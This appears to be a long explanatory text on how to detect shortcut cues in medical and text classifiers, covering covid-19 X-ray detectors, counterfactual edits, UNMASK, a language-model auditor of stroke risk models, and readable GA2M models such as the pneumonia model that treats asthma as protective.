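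Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to distinguish covid-19 from other pneumonia. They first cropped the images to the lungs, which removes most labels and arrows. When the covid-19 images came from Germany and the pneumonia images from NIH, the AUC was 1.00 on new images from those sources but 0.38 on images from elsewhere. A score below 0.5 means the network tended to rank patients the wrong way round, which strongly suggests it relied on some trace of the source. Taking both kinds of image from Valencia narrowed the gap between familiar and new sources but did not close it.

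Some models do not get worse in new settings. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a detector that did about as well on three outside collections as on later patients from its original source. It was not a very good detector, since it missed about half the positive cases in every collection. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* reports a more typical result, a drop in performance for a chest X-ray network.

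| Study | Training images | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Zech and colleagues | Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Zech and colleagues | NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Germany and NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Valencia | 0.96 | 0.63 |
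| *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* | One American collection | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* | One source | 0.82 (later patients) | 0.79 to 0.82 |

A drop at a new site does not prove that a model used a cue. Chance may explain some of it. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and neither of the networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse there. Sites also differ in how ill their patients are and in what counts as a positive case. The Mount Sinai labels, for instance, counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility. To check whether such differences explained the drop they found, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Valencia images, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of covid-19, and the drop remained.

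A model whose score holds steady at a new site may still rely on a misleading cue, because the new site may share that cue. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network can learn to detect the tube. It would pass a test at almost any hospital, yet it could miss newly arrived patients who have no tube and most need a diagnosis. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* mentions a covid-19 model that detected whether patients were lying down, which sicker patients tend to do at any hospital. The pneumonia triage model has the same problem. If every hospital sends most of its patients with asthma to intensive care, those patients will appear to be at low risk in every hospital's records.

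### Compare subgroups and report the worst

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut because the cue predicts the correct label in most cases. The important cases are those where the cue and the label disagree, such as cows on sand or waterbirds on land. The tester therefore groups the test set by combination of cue and label, calculates accuracy in each group, and reports the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy.

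Accuracy can be much lower in one group of inputs than overall. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise toxic online comments. It classified 92.6% of test comments correctly, but 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups. Each group combined one of the two labels with one of eight identities that comments mentioned, such as a religion or a sex.

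The groups of interest often contain very few examples. If a test set contains five waterbirds on land and the model gets four right, its accuracy in that group is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 96%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that this shortage makes results on such groups an unreliable basis for choosing between models. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam et al., 2026) notes that these tests can also reveal a disparity between groups without showing which part of the image is responsible.

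The choice of groups also matters. In the invented hospital, the triage model's predictions match the death rates of patients with and without asthma, so a comparison by diagnosis shows no error. Splitting the patients with asthma by the care they received would show that those without intensive care died much more often.

When many variables might serve as cues, the tester can instead select test cases so that none of these variables predicts the outcome. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* with a network that detected hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. They kept the 207 test images that showed fractures and chose about as many without fractures. When they chose these at random, the AUC was 0.77, and it was still 0.76 when they matched the two groups on age and sex. Matching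 on all the patient information they had, including body mass index and recent falls, lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, the AUC was 0.52, no better than chance.

Hospital variables alone, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. This is plausible because a doctor who strongly suspects a fracture orders a different kind of examination. When the researchers matched on all these variables together, they found that the network had learned very little about fractures beyond what the variables indicated. The network probably relied on differences between scanners, since a similar network could identify the scanner model from the image with an AUC of 1.00, but the matching doesn't show how much the scanner contributed by itself.

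Some of the variables, such as age, are real risk factors. A network that relies on them can still do harm, because a radiologist who combines its output with what she knows about the patient will count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues also ran the matching test on an earlier hip-fracture network. Its AUC stayed at 0.99, but they had fewer variables to match on.

### Edit one cue at a time

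The most direct way to test a suspected cue is a counterfactual edit, in which the tester changes only the cue and compares the model's outputs before and after. A convenient summary is the flip rate, which is the share of inputs not already assigned to the cue's class that the model moves to that class when the tester adds the cue.

Suppose a tester suspects that a pneumonia detector relies on one hospital's metal token. She collects 180 X-rays that lack the token and that the detector classifies as clear. When she pastes the token into each one, the classification changes to pneumonia for 63 of them (35%). Pasting anything into the image could affect the result, so she also tries a patch of ordinary background of the same size in the same corner. This changes the classification for 9 images (5%), so the token itself accounts for about 30 percentage points.

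The flip rate misses changes that do not cross the decision threshold. If the predicted probability rises from 10% to 45% and the threshold is 50%, the prediction does not flip. The change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, is therefore worth recording too. In this example, the log-odds rise by 2.0. Both measures work equally well for text classifiers, risk models and agents that use tools.

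Adding or removing the token is an intervention on the model's input. In the original images, the token is correlated with the hospital, the scanner and how ill the patients are, and any of these could explain why the detector's output is higher when the token is present. They can't explain a difference in output when the tester decides which images get the token. Comparing outputs with and without the token therefore measures the effect of do(token) on the output, without requiring a causal graph of the hospitals.

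As with the medication entry in PREDICT, this is the effect on the output, not on the patient. Changing the asthma entry would lower the triage model's output by the same amount whether asthma protected the lungs, led to better care or made patients come to hospital earlier in their illness.

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays to test the covid-19 detectors. Heat maps had suggested that the detectors were using the markers that label the left or right side of the body, so they swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of covid-19 rose by 13.85 in the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 in the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the output for the positive image as much, and only four raised the output for the negative image more.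 These figures come from one pair of images, so they show how strongly a detector can respond to a marker. Measuring how often it does so would require a flip rate over many images.

Unrealistic edits can mislead. A record that describes a patient as both fully alert and unconscious matches nobody in the training data, so training did not determine what the model should output for it. A pasted marker may leave a visible seam, which is why the random patches are important.

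An edit may also change two things at once. In another test, DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in a negative image up into the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, and the log-odds rose by 6.57. But this also covered whatever had been in the corners. To control for this, they moved random patches to the same corners, which had less effect.

Removing a cue may not change the model's prediction, because the model can get the same information from the rest of the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Erasing the token from such an image would leave other evidence of the hospital. A tester who removes a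 cue and sees no change should also try adding it to images from other sources.

### Search for cues that nobody suspected

Edits can test only the cues someone thinks of. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's portable scanners stored images with the colours inverted, so air looked white. A network could use this to separate emergency patients from ward patients without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only when they went through the images by hand.

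*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to search the data for such cues, using networks that each detect one property of an image. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative cases, a model could use that property as a cue. In COVIDx, a widely used public collection of covid-19 X-rays, contrast and sharpness each separated the cases, but neither did in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

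DeGrave and colleagues used a more open-ended method. They trained image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and vice versa, then examined what had changed. The networks altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and the edges of the image.

#### UNMASK: cues in text

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, automates both the search and the edits for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task does not logically require. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so a computer can check the whole training set for it.

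UNMASK then looks for patterns that are associated with a label. In MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the odds that a sentence pair is labelled a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains the word "never". UNMASK counts an association only if it is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in another.

These steps find patterns in the data, but a classifier may not use them. So UNMASK next takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and checks whether the classifier still favours the label associated with the pattern. If it does, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The short program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a language model from another developer checks the meaning. The researchers audited 100 rewritten examples and found that the original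 label was still correct in 94. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the probability it gives to the associated label falls significantly, and by more than three percentage points on average.

On MNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including known ones such as negation and many shared words between the two sentences. The edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and that RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, used six. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio of 10 would have put it near the top of a developer's list based only on the data, but neither classifier relied on it.

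For film reviews, the researchers tested 13 patterns with strong associations and found that BERT used none of them. They expected this because the patterns were words of praise or complaint, which express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. The result doesn't show that BERT ignores such words, because a rewritten review has to stay as positive or negative as before, and other words presumably carry the sentiment.

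In the toxic comments, UNMASK found ten patterns, six of which contained words for demographic groups. Together, those six covered all eight identities that human annotators had labelled except "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults. The programs can also sort the training data into groups, and retraining with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%.

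Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a rewrite can change other properties of a text too. Replacing "he never left" with "he stayed" removes the negation but also shortens the sentence, and sentence length was another of the ten MNLI patterns. When several patterns occur in the same text, GPT-4o removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. UNMASK also misses cues that a short program cannot express, such as topic or style.

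#### A language model as auditor

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether a language model can find faults in a risk model just by querying it for predictions. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which recruited 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained four kinds of model to predict death within six months, and the same four to predict death or dependency within six months, using 25 facts recorded about each patient on entry. They trained the models on patients who joined before April 1995 and held back the later patients.

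The researchers then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy. In some copies, the predicted risk was too low for a particular subgroup. Others had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. In the rest, an established risk factor appeared to protect patients, as asthma does in the pneumonia model.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had flaws. It could test a model only by inventing patients and seeing the model's predictions for them. A program evaluated its reports using rules the researchers had set in advance.

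GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%) and listed it first in 68. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. This is a strong result, but the flaws were large and the instructions described the three kinds of flaw to look for. A conventional program the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds found all 24 planted flaws. The study therefore does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described to it.

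It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too small to pass, typically a minor step in the predictions. Another 15% of the 1,089 described something that the program could not find at all. Even without a planted flaw, 21 of 24 audits reported at least one problem. Users of such an auditor need to check its reports, but they can do this with more queries and no patient data.

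Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the models that a doctor would not expect, since a model might have discovered something new about strokes. The eight unaltered models yielded 601, of which only 68 (11%) held up in patients who joined the trial later. Pairs of variables chosen at random held up 6% of the time. An ordinary statistical search of the training data gave a shorter list, of which 28% held up. When the researchers kept only the relationships that showed up clearly in the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the statistical search.

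GPT-6 Astra described the models accurately. The formulas it wrote to imitate them explained, on average, 97.6% of the variation in their log-odds. Most of the surprising relationships appeared in the models but not in later patients, presumably because the models had learned noise. The 68 that held up are still only associations that persisted after adjustment for the other recorded facts.

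## Read a model whose terms are visible: the pneumonia case

Querying a model reveals only the faults that the queries trigger. An intelligible model, also called a glass-box model, doesn't have this limitation because a person can read its complete calculation. The best-known fault found by reading a model is in the pneumonia model that treats asthma as protective.

### The rule learner and the neural network

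In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, where treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable. They had the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. They trained models on 9,847 of these records and tested them on the other 4,352.

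One of their programs learned if-then rules, such as one that predicted low risk for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) explain in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* why they could not aim for accuracy alone. When missed deaths and false alarms had equal weight, the rules were right about 89.9% of test patients, but they labelled almost everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The clinicians wanted the death rate in the low-risk group to be no more than about 1%. The researchers achieved this by giving a missed death 30 times the weight of a false alarm. The rules then labelled 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 died, though overall accuracy fell to 44.6%.

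A low-risk label meant a low risk of dying in hospital, because every patient in the records was an inpatient. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods on the same records and stated the assumption they had to make, which was that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. In Pearl's notation, the records give P(death | features) among patients whom doctors chose to admit, but the decision requires P(death | features, do(home treatment)). The researchers noted that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would provide ideal data but would be unethical.

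Asthma may break this assumption. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. The paper explains that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below average. Neither of the 1990s papers prints the asthma rule, so the story depends on this later account, whose first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the project as a graduate student.

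The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, though they could not confirm this by reading hundreds of numerical weights. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried more that it might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also look low-risk because doctors treat them aggressively. The group therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler model with one readable weight per feature.

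The group considered the neural network for a clinical trial but decided against it, so it never influenced anyone's care. Some retellings wrongly have a hospital using the network and sending patients with asthma home to die.

The decision also sacrificed less accuracy than people often suppose. Caruana and colleagues mention a dataset on which the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported these figures after testing 11 models on 686 patients from a later study. The outcome included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Logistic regression did unusually badly there. It scored 0.774 when trained on 1,601 patients but 0.829 when trained on 800 of them, which the researchers thought might be due to how they selected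 its variables. The rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the best network's 0.863. On the 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at about 0.02.

### How a GA2M works

Logistic regression is easy to read partly because it is rigid. Each additional year of age changes the log-odds of death by the same amount, whether the patient is 30 or 80. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each straight line with a curve of any shape. A GA2M also adds terms for selected pairs of features:

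ln(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_(i,j) f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here p is the probability of death and β0 is a constant. Each f_j is a curve that depends on one feature, and each f_ij depends on two features, so it can be shown as a heat map.

Caruana and colleagues build the curves by boosting, which means adding up many small corrections. All the curves start flat. The program takes one feature, such as age, and fits a shallow decision tree to the model's current errors. The tree divides patients into a few age ranges and assigns a correction to each. The program adds a fraction of each correction to the age curve, then moves to the next feature. It cycles through all the features many times. Each tree uses only one feature, so the sum of all the age trees depends on age alone and can be plotted on one graph.

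After fitting the single-feature curves, the program calculates the residuals, or remaining errors, and ranks every pair of features by how much of this error a joint term could remove. It keeps the highest-ranked pairs, choosing how many by testing on held-out parts of the training data. The pneumonia data had 46 features, so there were 1,035 possible pairs. The final model used 10 of them, for a total of 56 terms.

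Next, the program centres each term by subtracting its average over the training patients, so that zero on every graph means average risk. For a yes-or-no feature, the gap between the two values is the important quantity. If 10% of patients have a condition that lowers the log-odds by 0.4, the centred graph shows −0.36 for patients with it and +0.04 for the rest.

Finally, a technique called bagging repeats the whole procedure on random resamples of the training data. The pneumonia model averages 100 repetitions, and the spread between them gives each curve its error bars. Caruana and colleagues warn that bagging underestimates the true uncertainty. The bars also reflect only the chance involved in which patients were sampled, so a pattern caused by hospital practice can have very narrow error bars.

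Microsoft's open-source package InterpretML offers this kind of model under the name explainable boosting machine (EBM).

#### Converting a term to a probability

To predict a patient's risk of death, we add β0 and the patient's terms, then convert the total s to a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In the pneumonia data, 10.86% of patients died, so β0 is ln(0.1086/0.8914), or about −2.1. A patient whose terms sum to zero therefore has the average risk of 10.9%.

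Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the predicted risk to 14.7%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, so an 86-year-old with such a fever and otherwise average terms has a predicted risk of at least 32%.

A term of +1 always multiplies the odds by 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the other terms. It raises an average patient's probability from 10.9% to 24.9%, and raises a probability of 50% to 73%. The graphs use log-odds because a term then contributes the same amount for every patient with the same feature value.

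### What the 2015 models showed

Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the 14,199 pneumonia patients, using the same training and test sets as in the 1990s. They also trained another on a much larger dataset to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
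| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences in AUC on pneumonia are small. With 451 deaths in the test set, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because all the models were tested on the same patients. The results are good evidence that making the GA2M readable did not reduce its accuracy, but weak evidence that it was more accurate than the boosted trees.

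The GA2M also had the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, and no one had noticed these effects in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, that these patients got earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation. For chest pain, the investigation could start with the variable's name, which Cooper and colleagues' 1997 list gives as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. The variable may therefore indicate what kind of pneumonia the patient has, or how soon she came to hospital, rather than a history of heart trouble.

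Other curves reflected how the hospitals' data had been coded. The database recorded a zero both when a measurement was normal and when nobody had made it. Most patients had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and the model predicted a lower risk for them. Caruana and colleagues took this to mean that doctors do not order the test for patients who look healthy. However, the curve cannot distinguish untested patients from those with normal results.

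Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded values fell between 40 and 120. The curve still covers that range, but no patient's outcome determined its shape there. If another hospital entered an ordinary pulse of 75 for a patient, the model would add a meaningless number to that patient's risk.

The pair terms need the same scrutiny. In the term for age and cancer, cancer raised the predicted risk most in the youngest adults. Caruana and colleagues suggest that these patients had childhood cancers that treatment had not cured, a plausible but untested explanation.

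#### Readmission

The readmission model was trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and tested on 100,823 patients from the following year. It has 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study all of them, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to that patient's risk.

One patient had a 93% predicted probability of readmission. The largest terms were for the number of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. Another patient had nearly the same probability, but her six largest terms were all for drugs, mostly chemotherapy, immune suppressants and a treatment for nausea. Together, these terms added 1.54 to her log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7.

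As with the blood pressure medication in PREDICT, this gives her no reason to stop taking the drugs, since cancer probably explains both the treatment and the risk. Caruana and colleagues say that the model is not causal and that human experts have to infer the reasons behind its terms.

Not all of the curves rise or fall steadily. A few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many patients who visited that often were on dialysis and came in once or twice a week, so they were already receiving regular care. Logistic regression would have had to fit one straight line to both groups.

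### The same predictions can come from different curves

A curve in a GA2M shows exactly what the model adds for each value of a feature, but not what the feature would contribute on its own, because the curve depends on which other features are in the model. In the linear example with a cause X1 and an effect X2, the weight on X1 was 0.2 when X2 was available and 1 when it wasn't. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining would change the curves of correlated features that remain.

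The pneumonia model contains a case of this that affects the asthma term itself. One of its features is the number of diseases a patient has. According to Cooper and colleagues' 1997 list, this feature counts ten conditions, including asthma, so acquiring asthma raises the count by one. If we change the asthma entry and hold the count fixed, we are in effect comparing a patient who has asthma with one who has some other disease instead, such as heart failure or cancer.

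Suppose, using invented numbers, that the asthma term is 0.3 lower for patients with asthma than for those without, and that the curve for the number of diseases rises by 0.2 between zero and one. In an otherwise healthy patient, asthma also raises the disease count from zero to one, so the total change is −0.1, which reduces the model's predicted odds of death by 10%. Someone who read only the asthma graph would expect a reduction of 26%. The same applies to chronic lung disease, which is also in the count. A reader has to add up all the terms that asthma affects to find what the model predicts for it.

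Effects can also move between single and pair terms without changing any prediction. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, compares this to writing 10x as ax + bx, where a = 10 and b = 0, or a = 100 and b = −90. Similarly, in a GA2M we can add something to the age curve and subtract it from the pair term for age and cancer. The training procedure puts as much of the effect as possible into the single curves, which makes them more informative, but this is a choice about presentation.

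The choice of algorithm also affects the curves. Statisticians have traditionally fitted GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made by joining simple pieces. On the pneumonia data, a spline GAM found the same broad trends as the boosted trees, such as risk rising with age and high fever. But its accuracy was closer to logistic regression's, and it missed details such as the jumps in risk at certain ages. Caruana and colleagues think the boosted trees' extra detail is probably real, since it came with better accuracy. But some of that detail is dubious, including a fall in risk after age 100, where there were very few patients.

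If two features carry nearly the same information, an algorithm that penalises the number of terms may keep one and drop the other, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the dropped feature is unrelated to the outcome. Boosting tends to divide the effect between them, which can make each look minor. It is therefore worth fitting a second kind of GAM and giving more weight to patterns that appear in both models.

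### How to read the terms

The first step is to put the terms in a useful order. If there are fewer than about 50, Caruana and colleagues recommend grouping them as experts already do, such as by medical history and laboratory results. A longer list needs sorting by importance, for which they suggest combining several measures, including how much the AUC falls without the term and the most the term can add to or subtract from any patient's score. The second measure matters for safety because a term that affects only a few patients may hardly change the AUC but still determine what happens to them.

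It also helps if a clinician writes down the expected direction and rough shape of each curve before seeing it. People are good at inventing reasons for a result they have already seen, and a written expectation makes a surprise harder to explain away. Suspicious signs include a known danger that lowers the predicted risk, a sudden step at a round number, and a curve that bends where there is little data. The reader should check how many patients are behind each part of the curve and how the database defines the variable, including what a zero or a blank means.

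Small errors in the terms matter because the model adds them together. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana describes a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway whom such a model would rate as low-risk, because patients like this usually get very good treatment. He also claims that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a measured rate, but it is a good reason to keep reading the model's terms after finding the first fault.

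The reader then lists possible explanations for each surprising term. The feature may affect the treatment, or it may stand in for something the data do not include. It may overlap with another feature, as asthma does with the disease count. The curve may also be due to chance, data coding or a real effect the expert did not know about.

You can often test these explanations because they usually lead to different predictions. If the pattern is due to chance, it should disappear in new data. If it is due to overlap with another feature, it should change when you remove that feature and retrain the model. If it is due to treatment, doctors will have treated patients with the feature differently, and checking this requires treatment data.

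### Does intensive care explain the asthma term?

Caruana and colleagues present the intensive care explanation as fact, but they don't report how many patients with asthma received intensive care, and none of the model's 46 features records it. In his 2017 talk, Caruana adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Later clinical studies give some support to the pattern, but its cause remains uncertain.

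Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients over 12 years. The 139 with asthma were on average nine years younger than the others and less severely ill on arrival, but about the same proportion died. They were also no more likely to receive mechanical ventilation. It does not look as if especially intensive treatment saved the patients with asthma, though 139 patients are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and practice may have differed from that in American hospitals in the 1980s.

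A much larger American study, Zein, Love and Erzurum's *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality* (2017), did find lower mortality among people with asthma who were in hospital with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017) gives the results for 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and several more variables, patients with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying in hospital.

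Zein and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the overactive immune response in asthma helps the body clear infections. Their study does not establish this, and Healio's headline turns an association among hospital patients into a claim that asthma protects people. But if they are right, asthma might lower the risk of death even without extra care.

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* is a partial test, because its 2,469 patients with severe sepsis were all in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Access to intensive care cannot explain this difference, but the figures are not adjusted for age or severity, and doctors may have admitted patients with asthma to intensive care when they were less ill.

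The same kind of selection could have affected the original pneumonia data, which contained only hospital inpatients. Suppose that severe pneumonia kills 20% of patients and mild pneumonia 2%, regardless of asthma or treatment, and that the two are equally common. Doctors admit every severe case and, as a precaution, every mild case with asthma, but only a quarter of the other mild cases. Then 11% of inpatients with asthma die, compared with 16.4% of other inpatients, even though asthma does not affect anybody's risk. The model's severity measurements would correct for some of this, but not for differences that the database does not record.

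There is some indirect evidence for such caution. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* describes 473 pneumonia patients with asthma or another chronic lung disease. Those who used inhaled steroids, a common asthma treatment, were about twice as likely to be admitted to hospital, but no more likely to go to intensive care or die within 30 days. Only ten patients died, so the study could easily have missed a difference in deaths. The steroid users may also have had worse lung disease, which would be a good reason to admit them.

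Studies of asthma and Covid-19 show that hospital data can miss a danger that appears in the population as a whole, although Covid-19 is a different disease from most of the pneumonia in the 1980s records. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* combined seven studies of hospital patients and found no clear difference in deaths between those with and without asthma (odds ratio 0.87, confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10). *Relationship between asthma and severe COVID-19* covered a whole national population and found an age-standardised death rate of 304 per 100,000 among adults without asthma, 440 among people with asthma who took medium doses of inhaled steroids, and 555 among those on high doses. The higher doses probably indicate more severe asthma.

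The evidence therefore supports a lower death rate among some groups of hospital patients with asthma, but does not show that intensive care was the reason. The reason matters for triage because sending these patients home would be dangerous if intensive care kept them alive, but their risk at home might be low if their immune systems protected them. The asthma term is not a safe reason to send anyone home until there is evidence to distinguish between these explanations. That would take data on how ill patients were when they arrived, what care they received, and what happened to similar patients treated at home.

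### Where reading stops working

A GA2M can represent only the effects of single features and pairs of features. Caruana's 2017 talk gives the extreme example of parity, where the answer is whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Nothing short of the whole string gives any information about the answer, so a model limited to single digits and pairs learns nothing when the string has more than two digits. Few medical outcomes are like this, and the AUCs above suggest that the limit hurt performance little on pneumonia or readmission.

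Images are a much bigger problem. Each feature in the pneumonia model means the same thing for every patient, but the same pixel of a chest X-ray may show lung in one patient, rib in another and a metal token in a third. A separate curve for each pixel would predict poorly, and nobody could interpret a million curves. Text has a similar difficulty. A GAM can use word counts, and its term for "pneumonia" would be easy to read, but the word means something different in "no sign of pneumonia". Pair terms recover only a little of what word order conveys.

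One compromise is to have a neural network extract readable features, such as whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and give those to a GA2M. A doctor can then see how much the fluid adds to the predicted risk, but not whether the network detected the fluid itself or the type of scanner hospitals use for patients likely to have it.

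## Separate the effect of treatment from the patient's own risk

The asthma term in the pneumonia model is a single number, so readers could not tell from it whether the disease, the care or the admission policy made it negative. For a laboratory value, the model plots risk as a curve, and treatment often changes the shape of that curve in a recognisable way.

Hospital records contain only the outcomes that followed whatever care patients received. Suppose doctors treat a share π(x) of the patients whose laboratory value is x, picking them at random. The risk of death is r0(x) without treatment and r1(x) with it. The risk in the records is then

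r(x) = (1 − π(x)) · r0(x) + π(x) · r1(x)

A model trained on the records learns r(x), which van Geloven and colleagues call the risk "under current care", rather than the patient's own risk, r0(x). Even if r0(x) rises smoothly, r(x) can jump or fall at values of x where doctors start treating more patients and the treatment works.

### Steps and dips

In this invented example, treated patients have a 12% risk of death however high their marker level is. One hospital treats every patient at level 6 or above. At another, the share of patients treated rises from none at level 4 to all at level 8.

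| Marker level | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Observed risk, strict threshold | Observed risk, loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 12% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 16% | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 12% | 20% | 18% |
| 6 | 24% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 7 | 28% | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| 8 | 32% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

At level 2 the side effects of treatment outweigh its benefit, and at level 3 the risk is the same with or without treatment, so doctors should treat everyone above level 3. The strict hospital waits until level 6, which exposes its patients at levels 4 and 5 to an avoidable 4 and 8 percentage points of risk, respectively. Its observed risk rises until treatment starts at level 6, then drops suddenly. At the loose hospital, the observed risk rises and then falls where the untreated risk is highest.

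A triage model trained at either hospital would rate a patient at level 8 as safer than one at level 4. If both went home without treatment, the level 8 patient would have a 32% risk of death and the level 4 patient 16%.

Thresholds end up in the wrong place partly because people prefer round numbers, which are easy to remember, and partly because the research behind them can mislead. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* argues that a published cutpoint is often little more than the middle of the sample in the study that proposed it. If so, a study of sicker patients will tend to recommend a higher cutpoint, regardless of the treatment's effect.

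### The round-numbers study

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched real records for these marks. They used the pneumonia data from 1987 and 1988 and three successive collections of intensive care records from one Boston hospital: MIMIC-II (24,509 hospital stays), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540). They trained a GAM made of boosted trees on each dataset to predict death.

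The researchers noticed sudden steps in the pneumonia curves, and dips where risk should have risen. To explain these, they ran simulations like the one in the table above, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose use of a threshold. The simulated curves had the same kinds of steps and dips, so the researchers wrote a test for each.

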